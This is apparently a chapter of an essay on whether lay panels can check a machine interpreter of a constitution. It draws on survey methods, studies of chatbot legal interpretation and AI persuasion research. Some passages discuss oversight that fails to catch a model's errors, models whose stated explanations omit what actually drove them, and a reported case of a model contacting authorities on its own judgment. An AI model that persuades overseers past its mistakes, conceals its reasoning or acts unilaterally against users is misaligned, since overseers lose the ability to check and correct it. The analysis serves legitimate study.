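The experiment does not fully separate acceptance from fidelity, though, because participants did not see the provision and could not check the court's reading of it. Some may have suspected that judges can stretch old language more easily than new, and so supported the older provision less partly because they doubted the ruling was faithful to it. Showing participants the same clear clause with two different dates would reduce this problem.

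Support does not necessarily fall steadily as a constitution ages, either. In another part of the study, participants rated hypothetical state constitutions from five years. They were more willing to let judges strike down laws under constitutions from 1949 or 1986 than under one from 1868, but the gap between 1868 and 1986 was only about a tenth of the standard deviation between participants. A constitution from 1780 received as much support as the twentieth-century ones. Brown and Krewson suspect that the date reminded people of the American founding, although they admit they thought of this explanation only after seeing the result. A very old constitution might therefore regain some acceptance as a national symbol.

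The younger the constitution, the more participants wanted judges to favour its original meaning over current views. The largest difference, between constitutions from 1780 and 1986, was 0.30 points on a 13-point scale, so the effect was small. Still, it suggests that some people will accept original meaning as the standard while a constitution is new but become less willing to accept it as the constitution ages. A country that chose its standard at the founding could find that later panels no longer agreed with the choice.

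### Telling a panel what its verdict is for

Before panellists hear a case, officials should tell them which standard the country has adopted. Otherwise one member may report what the words mean to her while another reports what he can tolerate, and nobody will know how to combine their answers.

| Standard | What officials should tell the panel | What it means if most members reject a ruling |
|---|---|---|
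| Original meaning | Your verdict is evidence of how the first readers understood the text, and historical evidence may outweigh it. | The ruling may be unfaithful, or the words may have changed their meaning. |
| Present meaning | You are witnesses to what the words mean now. If they require a result you dislike, call the ruling faithful. | The ruling probably does not fit the words as people now use them, unless they are technical terms. |
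| Present acceptance | Tell us whether you can live with this ruling. Your answer will not settle what the text means. | People may want a different rule, even if the machine has read the present one correctly. |

If officials report acceptability as fidelity, they may try to fix an interpreter that is working properly. Suppose 90% of the machine's rulings are faithful throughout its first century, but the share that panels accept falls from 70% to 50% because the charter has aged. Officials who publish the acceptance rate as a fidelity score will wrongly report that the machine is getting worse. They may then adjust it to bring acceptance back to 70%, and if they do this by making its rulings more popular, it could become less faithful while its score improves.

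Mislabelling acceptance as fidelity can also hide the loss of a right. A panel might accept a ruling by the machine that let the state jail a speaker like Brandenburg. If officials then reported that the ruling was faithful to the charter, they would imply that the charter had never protected him, when the panel had said only that it found the ruling acceptable.

The public would also lose, because voters who believe the charter already requires what they want have no reason to amend it. In the popular president's case, an accurate report would show that most panellists could not accept the ruling even though the charter required it. Her supporters would then know that they had to change the two-term limit, if the charter allowed it, and that replacing the interpreter would not help.

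## What changes when the interpreter is a machine

Premise 5 of the argument for lay panels is that neither the interpreter nor a shared error produces the panellists' agreement. A human judge can make this premise false by persuading a panel or by sharing its mistakes. But a language model learns to read from the public's writing, can explain its rulings to every citizen separately, and might eventually write much of what people read about the charter. Any of these could lead a panel to endorse a ruling that misreads the text.

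### Asking chatbots what words mean

American judges have already consulted chatbots about legal texts. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaping company had installed an in-ground trampoline on which somebody was later injured. Its insurance covered "landscaping", and the two sides disagreed about whether the word's ordinary meaning included this work. In a concurring opinion that EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) reproduces, Judge Kevin Newsom suggested that judges who care about ordinary meaning should consider whether language models might help them find it. He wanted models used only as "additional datapoints" beside dictionaries, canons and context, according to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*. Chatbots did not decide the case, because the company lost on the ground that it had said on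 its insurance application that it did not build recreational or playground equipment, as Colorado Lawyer (2026) explains.

Newsom tried again later that year in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robbery case before his federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier, and a sentencing rule increased the punishment of a robber who "physically restrained" a victim. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its ordinary meaning, ten times each. The wording of the 30 answers varied, which worried him at first, but he found that they shared a "common core" in which restraint required tangible force from a person's body or an object. He came to find the variation reassuring, because people stopped in the street would also give slightly different definitions with a common core.

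Newsom thought pointing a gun fell outside this definition, though he voted to uphold the sentence because the court's earlier decisions required it. But he had asked the chatbots only to define the phrase, and the hard question was whether the definition covered pointing a gun. One of Claude's answers included blocking someone's path, which a robber can do without touching anyone. Judges who presumably all knew the phrase had already disagreed about guns. Judge Rosenbaum, who also wrote separately in the case, counted at least five other federal appeals courts that required something more physical and four that did not.

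Thirty answers from chatbots are also much weaker evidence than answers from thirty people, because ten answers from one model show only how consistently that model answers. Likewise, agreement among the copies of the judge in *AGI and Lock-in* isn't independent confirmation.

### Testing models against people

Newsom put his hope in the range of writing that models learn from, which runs from novels to comment threads. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning from so much text is enough. They used 138 hypothetical insurance disputes that more than 1,300 American native English speakers had already judged, with about 30 answers to each. In one dispute, a driver's policy covers accessories in his car, and an accident damages his satnav. The researchers asked 15 models whether the insurance covered each loss. They worded the question in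 nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or asking whether the model agreed that the loss was not covered.

Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer to all nine versions of the question. This makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because one version contained a double negative that people also find confusing. But even without the four most troublesome versions, the answers were unanimous only a third of the time. Three models gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the plainest version. GPT-4 was the most stable, giving the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes.

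GPT-4 also came closest to human judgment. Its answers to the plainest version predicted the human majority in 83 per cent of disputes, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing "covered". The researchers had used the human answers to decide how to read GPT-4's probabilities, so a judge without those answers would probably do a little worse. In one dispute that GPT-4 got wrong, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her, but only 17 per cent of people did.

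Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that is wrong in one case out of six defeats its purpose. That standard seems too strict, since Martínez found that real courts had matched the popular reading only about four times in five. The better objection is that a model's answer depends on how the question is worded. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues had already shown, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, how easily small edits to a prompt change the answer, so a lawyer who chooses the wording can try different versions until she gets the answer she wants. A country could fix the wording in advance, but then whoever wrote the question would have some influence over every ruling.

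Newer systems may well do better, since Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tested more advanced models on a related skill, recognising the legal philosophy behind a judicial opinion. The models agreed with law-trained readers about as closely as those readers agreed with one another. But a model that reliably recognises an originalist opinion could still fail to predict how ordinary people read a clause.

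A better test needs questions with known answers. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) looks for them in contract law, where people agree that the goal of interpretation is to find the term the parties would have written. Researchers can't test a machine interpreter this way on a constitution until people agree which meaning counts.

### When the machine reads as the public does

If a future model predicted lay readings very well, it would be a useful guide to how people now understand words, but a lay panel would be a poor check on it.

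To see why, take 1,000 cases in which the charter has two possible readings and only one is faithful to its original meaning. The panel's majority prefers the faithful reading in 800 of them. The machine always adopts the reading it expects the panel to prefer, and it predicts the panel correctly 83 per cent of the time, whether or not the panel is right. (I.e. GPT-4's figure, borrowed for illustration; the rest is invented.)

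| | Panel endorses | Panel rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful rulings** | 664 | 34 |
| **Unfaithful rulings** | 166 | 136 |

The panel endorses 95 per cent of the faithful rulings and 55 per cent of the unfaithful ones, so it is about 1.7 times as likely to endorse a faithful ruling as an unfaithful one. This likelihood ratio would be 4 if the machine had reached its rulings without regard to how the panel reads the constitution. If the machine predicted the panel's reading perfectly, the panel would endorse all 1,000 rulings, including the 200 unfaithful ones, and the ratio would be 1.

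This can happen even if nobody designs the machine to imitate the public. A model that learns English from present-day writing will probably take "dollars" in the modern sense, as the panellists do, so they will endorse its mistake. A model trained only on text from the charter's own time would share fewer of their errors. The problem is also much smaller for someone who thinks a charter means what its words mean now. On that view, a machine that predicts how people understand plain words is reading those words correctly.

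The machine and the panel may share habits of reasoning as well as a language. Simon (2026), in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?*, notes that machine learning builds on human performance. He argues that the predominant strand of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning, and that these violations arise from the mental processes that let people make complex decisions. If he is right, a machine trained on judicial opinions could repeat the judges' faults, and panellists who think the same way might not notice.

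Panellists might also consult a chatbot before they vote. If it runs on the same model as the interpreter, a panellist who follows its advice only repeats the interpreter's reading.

### How people judge a machine judge

A panellist may also vote for or against a ruling because of what she thinks of machines. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave each of 1,710 Americans a story in which an arbitrator refuses a man a refund for a camera, or a court denies him bail or gives him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. A human made the decision in some versions and an algorithm in others, and the story described both as highly competent. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the fairness of the procedure 0.47 points lower on average when the algorithm decided. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the difference was 0.58 points.

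Participants in the second experiment also gave higher ratings when John had a hearing (by 0.29 points) and when other people could follow how the decision was made (by 0.30). Both effects were about the same for humans and algorithms. Together they are as large as the penalty for being a machine, so an algorithm that offered both would seem roughly as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

Chen and colleagues estimated that participants' doubts about accuracy explained about 29 per cent of the difference between human and machine, and doubts about thoroughness another 27 per cent. The feeling that John had no chance to voice his arguments explained only 2 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that these estimates rest on strong causal assumptions, but they suggest that people mostly distrust the machine's competence. A panellist who thinks machines make many mistakes has a reason to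 expect an unfaithful ruling before she reads it. If that reason decides her vote, the vote adds no evidence about the case in front of her.

Distrust of this kind weakens rejections as evidence but not endorsements. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 panellists reject anything a machine decides, and that the other 90 endorse 80 per cent of faithful rulings and 20 per cent of unfaithful ones. Then 72 endorse a faithful ruling and 18 an unfaithful one, so an endorsement is still four times as likely for a faithful ruling as for an unfaithful one. But 82 reject an unfaithful ruling and 28 a faithful one, so the ratio for rejections falls from four to about 2.9. If the 10 instead endorsed anything a machine decided, only endorsements would become weaker evidence.

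Human involvement can remove the distrust without improving the decisions. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, some of whom read about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. The human reviewed the recommendation either thoroughly or briefly, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. Even brief review eliminated the difference in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions, although among Black liberals the difference only shrank. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people viewed decisions made by a human and an AI together much as they viewed human decisions. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic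 process look legitimate.

A lay panel is also a form of human oversight, so its existence might lead the public to trust the machine's rulings more, even if its members only skim the summary before voting. The effect could be weaker than in the experiments, because the human there had the final say and a panel that only reviews rulings does not. Still, a country that judged the panel by public confidence could easily conclude that it was working when it was catching no errors.

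All these studies measured perceived fairness, and none measured whether people thought a ruling matched a text. A panellist could think a machine's procedure was unfair and still recognise that it had read the clause correctly. How often people separate these judgments about a machine is unknown, but the experiments on preference give little reason to expect that they usually do.

### A persuasive explanation

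A panel has to hear why the machine ruled as it did. In *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), 4,250 participants judged public decisions by humans and machines, and they thought both fairer when the decisions came with reasons. Reasons tailored to the individual raised the perceived fairness of machine decisions more than that of human ones. Explanations can therefore help a government that wants people to accept automated decisions, but they can also win approval for a mistaken ruling.

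The best evidence of how persuasive a machine can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation, and how much further the AI moved it.

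| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it said more. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were misleading them, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

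This matters most for the historical facts that a panel needs. To defend its refusal of a jury for 25 dollars, the machine would have to tell panellists the history of the silver dollar. If that history is accurate, it corrects a mistake they would otherwise have made, and persuasion improves the verdict. But a machine that had the history wrong could offer just as many dates and weights and, on Hackenburg's evidence, would probably convince the panellists about as well.

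Persuasion could make panellists' endorsements much weaker evidence that a ruling is faithful, as a rough calculation shows. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Suppose that, before any explanation, 80 per cent of panellists would endorse a faithful ruling and 20 per cent an unfaithful one. If the explanation wins over 48 per cent of those who would have said no, whether or not the ruling is faithful, the figures rise to about 90 and 58 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.5, and most panellists now endorse the unfaithful ruling.

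The real effect might be smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade, whereas a country could instruct its interpreter to explain both sides. The participants were also giving opinions about policy, and people's views may shift less when they are based on a sentence in front of them than on a general political outlook. On the other hand, a panel would vote straight after the conversation, when the effects were strongest. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

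A machine interpreter could become more persuasive even if nobody wanted it to. If officials adjust the machine whenever panels reject its rulings, they will keep the versions whose explanations panels accept. Some of those versions will interpret the charter better and others will only argue better, and officials cannot tell from the panels' votes which kind they have kept.

The explanation may also leave out what produced the ruling. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which gave models hints and checked whether they mentioned using them. In most settings, the models mentioned the hints they used less than a fifth of the time. Human judges are not obviously more candid. The lawyer Jerome Frank argued in 1930 that they mostly reach a tentative conclusion and then look for reasons to support it. With either kind of interpreter,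 panellists can check whether the stated reasons support the ruling, but they can't confirm that those reasons led to it.

### Rulings that change the language

Over a longer period, an interpreter might win agreement by changing how people use the charter's words. This is conjecture, but each step is plausible. Suppose the machine wrongly rules that the police conduct a "search" only if they enter a building, and 80% of panellists object. The ruling stands, and journalists, teachers and chatbots repeat its definition. Two generations later, most panellists have grown up with the narrow sense, and 80% endorse the same ruling. Officials who look only at the votes will wrongly think that the machine has improved.

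Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Chatbots therefore could change how people understand words, but whether that has begun to happen is a separate empirical question.

Human courts can influence usage too, but judges often disagree in public. In *Deleon*, Judge Rosenbaum argued that the court had misunderstood "physically restrained", and a later lawyer can find that argument and revive it. A single machine that publishes one answer leaves no record of other readings unless someone requires it to, and people who hear only one reading of a clause may forget that there were others. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses legal interpretation as one of the areas where models may settle the meaning of open terms.

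Originalists can still call the narrow reading of "search" a mistake no matter how many people come to share it, although a panel would no longer detect it. Defenders of present meaning have the same problem as Collins, because on their view too the machine's error becomes correct once the public adopts it. Schauer or Foley could reply that usage the interpreter created should not count, but someone would have to identify that usage, and people rarely know where they learned a word.

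### Charters written for machines

AI companies already write what they call constitutions for their systems. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has used written principles to guide its models' behaviour, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues describe research at Princeton on how consistently different models apply such rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models failed to reach a consensus in more than half of the scenarios tested.

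One of Anthropic's reported rules is that responses should be "less risky for humanity in the long run". Anthropic said that its Claude Opus model might try to contact the authorities if it concluded that a user was doing something egregiously immoral, such as faking the results of a clinical trial. Nadeem and colleagues suggest that the model may have been following this rule. Another reader could take the same words as a reason for caution, since an AI that reports people on partial information also creates risks.

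Nadeem and colleagues observe that legal systems use precedent, canons and detailed regulations to limit disagreement over what rules mean, and that AI training methods have few equivalents. They propose computational versions of these tools, which could make models agree more often without making their interpretations correct.

These texts raise a difficulty for premise 2, that a charter's original meaning is what ordinary readers understood. Solum's defence of a similar claim depends on the public having been the audience of the United States Constitution. A company might instead write a constitution mainly for the model that will follow it. If a text's meaning depends on what its intended audience understood, ordinary readers could understand every word of that constitution and their reading still would not settle its meaning, because the company was not relying on what they knew.

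A model can misread a text, so the text does not simply mean whatever the model takes it to mean. Solum's test of what a text made accessible to its audience leaves room for misreading, and it could apply to a model too. But the Princeton results suggest that there may be no single machine reader to consult. If several models would have read a rule differently on the day the company adopted it, Fallon's objection to the idea of one public meaning applies here as well.

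One could still argue that ordinary readers' judgments should count because the model learned English from text that people wrote, and the drafters wrote in that language, so the conventions that give the words their meaning are public. This argument is good for everyday words but weaker for terms that the company has defined in its own way or explained to the model through training examples that outsiders never see. Ordinary readers would need those examples to understand the terms, just as Solum's farmer needed a lawyer.

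People who have to live with a machine's decisions need to know what its rules require, much as Schauer's prosecutor needs to know what she may do this afternoon. This argument from fairness would hold even if the drafters had used a private code. It is a reason to write the rules so that the public can understand them, or to hold the machine to the public's reading, but it does not show that the public's reading is what the drafters communicated.

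A national charter would probably have two audiences: the citizens who debate it and vote on it, and the machine that applies it. McGinnis and Rappaport's specialist similarly addresses a patient and a doctor at once. The vote gives ordinary readers a claim over the charter's meaning that the machine does not have, because they agreed to be bound by what they read. If the drafters also gave the machine a longer commentary that the voters never saw, an originalist should treat it like Madison's secret notes, as possible evidence of the meaning with no authority of its own. Ordinary readers have no such claim when a company adopts a constitution for its model without asking the public to ratify it.

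## How to question a lay panel and how much its answer proves

Honest panellists can still give a misleading verdict. They may vote for the result they like, or something other than the text may lead them all to the same answer. A country can reduce both problems by asking its questions carefully, and it can estimate how much the remaining problems weaken the verdict. It could draw on the experience of American courts, which have accepted evidence from large groups of laypeople for decades, often in disputes over trademarks and advertising.

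### Surveys in trademark cases

Sixty years ago nobody was sure that courts could accept surveys, as Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) recount in *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, a chapter of a manual for American judges. Critics doubted whether a sample could represent everyone, and they objected that the answers were hearsay because the respondents were not in court. Judges now ask whether the researcher's methods are sound. They have accepted surveys on whether a product name is generic, whether an advertisement misleads people, and whether shoppers confuse one brand with another.

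A company that calls individual customers as witnesses is unlikely to pick ones who would hurt its case. A survey researcher has to choose people by a stated plan, ask them all the same questions, and let the other side inspect the answers. A country could hold its panels to the same rules.

A lay panel study could most usefully borrow the control group from the surveys used in advertising and trademark cases. Suppose a company complains that a rival's commercial makes a false claim about a painkiller, and 40 per cent of the people who watch the commercial believe the claim. Some of them may have believed it beforehand, and others may be guessing. The researcher therefore randomly assigns other people to watch the same commercial without the claim. If 8 per cent of them believe it anyway, the claim in the commercial accounts for the other 32 percentage points. In *CytoSport v. Vital Pharmaceuticals*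 (2009), 51.9 per cent of the test group confused the two companies' products, but so did 26.5 per cent of the control group, so the net figure was 25.4 percentage points. Diamond's *Control Foundations* argues that a suitable control can eliminate nearly all competing explanations of a survey's result.

Trademark law can rely on survey answers because the case is about what consumers believe. If shoppers wrongly think two drinks come from the same company, that belief is itself the confusion at issue. A panel's belief that a ruling is faithful to a charter doesn't make it faithful, except perhaps on the view that a charter means whatever present readers take its words to mean. So trademark surveys are a good guide to questioning a panel, but they give an originalist no reason to trust its answers.

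### From brands to statutes

During the argument in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), Chief Justice John Roberts wondered whether the most useful way to find a statute's natural meaning would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Bryan Garner, one of the lawyers in the case, replied that legal language would leave them "a little bit befuddled", Grove reports.

Shlomo Klapper, Soren Schmidt and Tor Tarantola have run polls of roughly this kind. *Ordinary Meaning from Ordinary People* argues that the best way to find a disputed term's ordinary meaning is to ask ordinary people how they would read and apply it. A survey can show people a whole provision, whereas a corpus search may find very few examples of a word in such a specific context.

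Sytsma's *Ordinary Meaning and Consilience of Evidence* describes an experiment on the familiar ban on vehicles in a park. Each participant read one of six versions, most of which explained why the authorities had introduced the ban. Overall, 80 per cent thought the ban covered cars, 66 per cent mopeds, 31 per cent bicycles and 29 per cent skateboards. But in the version where the ban followed an accident in which a skateboarder crashed into a family, 60 per cent thought it covered bicycles and 59 per cent skateboards.

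The more participants approved of the ban, the fewer things they thought it covered. Perhaps people who like a rule read it more narrowly, but someone who thinks a ban covers bicycles may also like it less for that reason. Klapper and colleagues say that a researcher can measure preferences and control for them "in some degree", and Sytsma thinks readers should take that qualification seriously. If people dislike a rule because of how they read it, adjusting for the dislike will also remove part of the reading that the researcher wanted to measure.

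Klapper and colleagues also asked 534 people a version of the question in *MCI v. AT&T* (1994). A statute required telephone companies to file their rates with a federal agency, which could "modify any requirement". The agency made filing optional for every long-distance company except AT&T. The Supreme Court held that "modify" allowed only modest changes. In the survey, 52 per cent agreed with the dissent that the law allowed the agency's action.

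That 52 per cent majority can't show who was right. With 534 participants, sampling error alone is about four percentage points in either direction. The survey also asked how far people agreed that the action was "allowed under the law", and people tend to agree with whatever statement a researcher gives them. Diamond and colleagues estimate that this habit inflated agreement by about 10 per cent across a number of studies, which is more than enough to produce the majority.

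Grove objects that the statute's main audience was the agency and the companies, which knew the history of telephone regulation, and not the general public. Klapper and colleagues accept that experts in rate regulation would understand "modify" differently. The objection is weaker for a charter that the public debated and ratified. But Grove's more basic point is that the reader who matters is a legal construct, and that applies to charters too.

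Advocates of corpus research complain instead that the context of a survey easily changes its answers. In one of Tobia's studies, more than 80 per cent of laypeople denied that a drone is a vehicle, although "unmanned aerial vehicle" is a common name for one. Sytsma points out that the question came soon after one about toy cars, in a list that also included pogo sticks and baby strollers, so the participants may well have pictured a toy drone.

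Sytsma thinks surveys and corpus searches agree more often than their advocates suppose. Earlier researchers had searched a corpus and found no example of anyone calling an aeroplane a vehicle, while about three-quarters of Tobia's participants said it was one. Sytsma searched another corpus more thoroughly and found several examples. He also found examples for every other kind of thing that most participants called a vehicle, though his example for a Second World War truck was a Jeep. Some of the apparent conflict therefore came from incomplete searches. He recommends using both methods because each can expose mistakes in the other.

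In *Reading Law with Linguistics*, Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues combined linguistic theory, examples of usage and a survey of ordinary Americans to ask whether a kit of unassembled gun parts is a "firearm". They concluded that the kits the government had identified were. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the government's rule on such kits and cited a brief by the same scholars, but for a point of linguistic theory, that people sometimes use the name of a manufactured object for an unfinished one. The decision is therefore weak evidence that the Court would give much weight to a survey.

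Tobia's *Surveys and Experiments in Statutory Interpretation* (2025) introduces this kind of research as a way to test judges' claims about what a statute meant to the public when it was enacted. Macleod's *Finding Original Public Meaning* uses experimental conditions designed to limit bias. A panel that reviews a machine interpreter needs the same protection, because officials might act on the panel's answer.

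### Asking about the clause first

A session could begin with the clause and the agreed facts. Each panellist would write down, alone, what she thinks the clause requires before seeing the ruling and its explanation, so that neither could influence her first answer. If she then changes her mind, officials will have both answers and can look at why.

Courts know that the order of questions can bias a survey. In a 1980 case between a tobacco company and a cinema chain, researchers told people how much tar each cigarette contained and then asked which they preferred. People preferred the one with less tar, and the court recognised that the survey's structure was biased. There is less direct evidence that asking about a constitutional clause first produces better readings of it, but doing so takes almost no extra effort.

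The form of the question also affects the answer. When researchers asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life, 62 per cent picked "to think for themselves" from a list of five options, but only 5 per cent gave that answer when there was no list. If officials ask a panel whether "dollars" means silver coins or modern money, they suggest that the word's meaning might have changed. An open question better shows how people read the clause unaided.

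But somebody has to sort the written answers into categories. In *Coca-Cola v. Tropicana*, an expert reported that 43 per cent of respondents thought an advertisement showed freshly squeezed juice. The court read the answers itself and counted no more than 15 per cent. The people who sort a panel's answers should therefore not know which reading the machine adopted, and the machine should not do the sorting, because its reading is what the panel is meant to test. Officials should publish the answers so that others can check the sorting.

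Panellists also need to be able to say that they don't know, or that the text leaves the matter open. Otherwise some will guess, and officials will count the guesses as readings. Diamond and colleagues report that an explicit "don't know" option commonly increases the proportion who choose it by 20 to 25 per cent. Some research suggests that the option also discourages people who could have given a real answer from giving one, so officials should try the question on a small group before settling its form.

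### Hiding the winner, or changing it

One way to stop panellists from favouring a side is to remove the details that identify it. If the participants in Kahan's experiment had read only that "some people" left water containers in the desert, their answers could not have depended on whether those people were aid workers or construction workers. This method fails when the case is famous or when those details also matter legally. For example, a panel could hardly review a ruling on a president's third term without realising who would benefit.

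Officials can also hide which reading is the machine's. Researchers who prepare surveys for litigation try to keep both respondents and interviewers from knowing who is paying, because people may adjust their answers to suit the sponsor. A panel could compare two unlabelled readings, in random order, in a session run by someone who doesn't know which one the machine chose. Panellists who distrust machines then wouldn't know which reading to vote against. Random order matters because people tend to favour the first option in a list they read and the last in a list they hear.

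When officials can't hide the result, they can vary it, as in the imaginary experiment that swapped a tenant and a landlord. Suppose the machine reads the two-term limit as covering a president who served most of another president's term and then won one election. Half the panellists, chosen at random, could read about an imaginary president they would probably support, and the other half about one they would probably oppose. This requires far more than twelve people, and officials have to know which presidents each panellist would like.

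Telling panellists to ignore the result is much easier, but a similar instruction failed when Simon and Scurich gave it. Diamond and colleagues explain that such instructions work only in part because people often can't tell where their impressions came from, so they can't set aside the ones that came from what they were told to ignore.

### Rulings with known answers

Even with these precautions, officials will not know how often a panel endorses a wrong ruling. They can find out by mixing in some rulings whose fidelity scholars have already settled, without telling the panel which ones they are. The settled rulings are what IMS Legal, a litigation consultancy, calls an internal control, because the same people judge them and the other rulings. An external control would use a separate group of people.

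Including rulings known to be wrong would expose a habit of agreeing. Suppose that 10 of every 100 panellists call any ruling faithful, and that the other 90 judge correctly three times in four. Then about 78 endorse a faithful ruling and about 33 endorse an unfaithful one. The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is therefore about 2.4, instead of the 3 it would be if all 100 judged correctly three times in four. Officials who saw only the 78 endorsements could not detect the problem, but they could if they also saw about 33 panellists endorse a ruling known to be wrong.

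A good control resembles the real case in everything except the feature being tested. In the dispute over the Baltimore Colts' old name, a court noticed that the comparison name, "Baltimore Horses", was less attractive for a sports team. Settled rulings used as controls need to be about as difficult and as popular as the ruling under review. Almost everyone would reject a ruling that gave a state three senators, but that does not show how well they read the word "unusual". A list full of absurd rulings might also make the real one look sensible, much as the pogo sticks may have affected the question about drones.

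Suitable rulings may be scarce, because whether a ruling is settled may depend on one's view of what a charter means. A country that stored its first readers' answers to test cases would have a supply of rulings that at least show how those readers applied the text. The machine's own confident rulings would be unsuitable, because they might contain the errors the panel is supposed to catch.

### A separate question about preferences

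Officials can ask panellists both what the text requires and what result they would like. The second question gives people a separate place to record their approval, as the question about blame did in Struchiner's experiment. It also shows officials which panellists voted against their own wishes.

Choosing when to ask panellists for their preferences is difficult. If they state them after reading the clause, the clause may have influenced them, as may have happened with the ban on vehicles. If they state them just before, they may feel obliged to read the clause consistently with what they said. Officials could ask weeks earlier, among questions on other subjects. Or they could ask a separate group drawn from the same population, which would show how popular the result is but not how each panellist feels about it.

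### How much one vote proves

A simple model shows how useful these measures are. All its values are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a panel reviewing constitutional rulings.

Suppose a panellist votes according to her approval of the result with probability *w*, and reports her reading of the text with probability 1 − *w*. When she reports her reading, it leads to the correct answer with probability *r*. When she votes by approval, she favours the ruling with probability *a*. Then:

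P(says faithful | faithful) = (1 − *w*)*r* + *wa*

P(says faithful | unfaithful) = (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*) + *wa*

The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is the first line divided by the second. The table uses *r* = 0.75. Its last column gives the ratio for a rejection, which is how many times more probable a rejection is if the ruling is unfaithful than if it is faithful.

| *w* | *a* | Endorse a faithful ruling | Endorse an unfaithful ruling | Ratio for an endorsement | Ratio for a rejection |
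|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 75% | 25% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 (popular) | 84% | 64% | 1.31 | 2.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 (unpopular) | 36% | 16% | 2.25 | 1.31 |

Approval adds the same amount, *wa*, to both lines of the formula, which brings their ratio closer to 1. This amount is larger when the ruling is more popular. As before, a vote against the panel's preference is stronger evidence than a vote in line with it.

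A value of 0.6 for *w* is pessimistic. If *w* is instead 0.22, which matches the average effect on the public in Kahan's experiment, an endorsement of the popular ruling has a ratio of about 2.0.

Another assumption in the model is that a result is equally popular whether or not the ruling is faithful. But some people like a ruling because they think it follows the text, and their approval is then weak evidence that it does. With *w* at 0.6, if *a* were 0.9 for a faithful ruling but 0.6 for an unfaithful one, the ratio would be about 1.8 instead of 1.31.

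### Why a bigger panel may not help

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the result now called the Condorcet jury theorem. If the members of a group vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each member is right three times in four, a majority of a three-person group is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of an eleven-person group about 97 per cent. But if each member is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

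The theorem requires panellists to have better-than-even odds of judging correctly for faithful and unfaithful rulings separately. A panel that votes partly by approval may meet this condition for faithful rulings but not for unfaithful ones. With *w* at 0.6 and a popular ruling, a panellist judges a faithful ruling correctly 84 per cent of the time but an unfaithful one only 36 per cent. If the two kinds are equally common, her average is 60 per cent, but an average above 50 per cent does not satisfy the theorem when the odds for one kind are below even.

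In a panel of twelve, at least seven members endorse the faithful ruling about 99 per cent of the time and the unfaithful one about 76 per cent, a ratio of about 1.3. In a panel of 100, more than half endorse each ruling over 99 per cent of the time, and the ratio is almost exactly 1. Adding panellists therefore makes the majority almost worthless as evidence. A large panel would likewise reject an unpopular ruling whether or not it was faithful. With these values, a large panel's majority distinguishes faithful from unfaithful rulings only if *a* lies between one-third and two-thirds.

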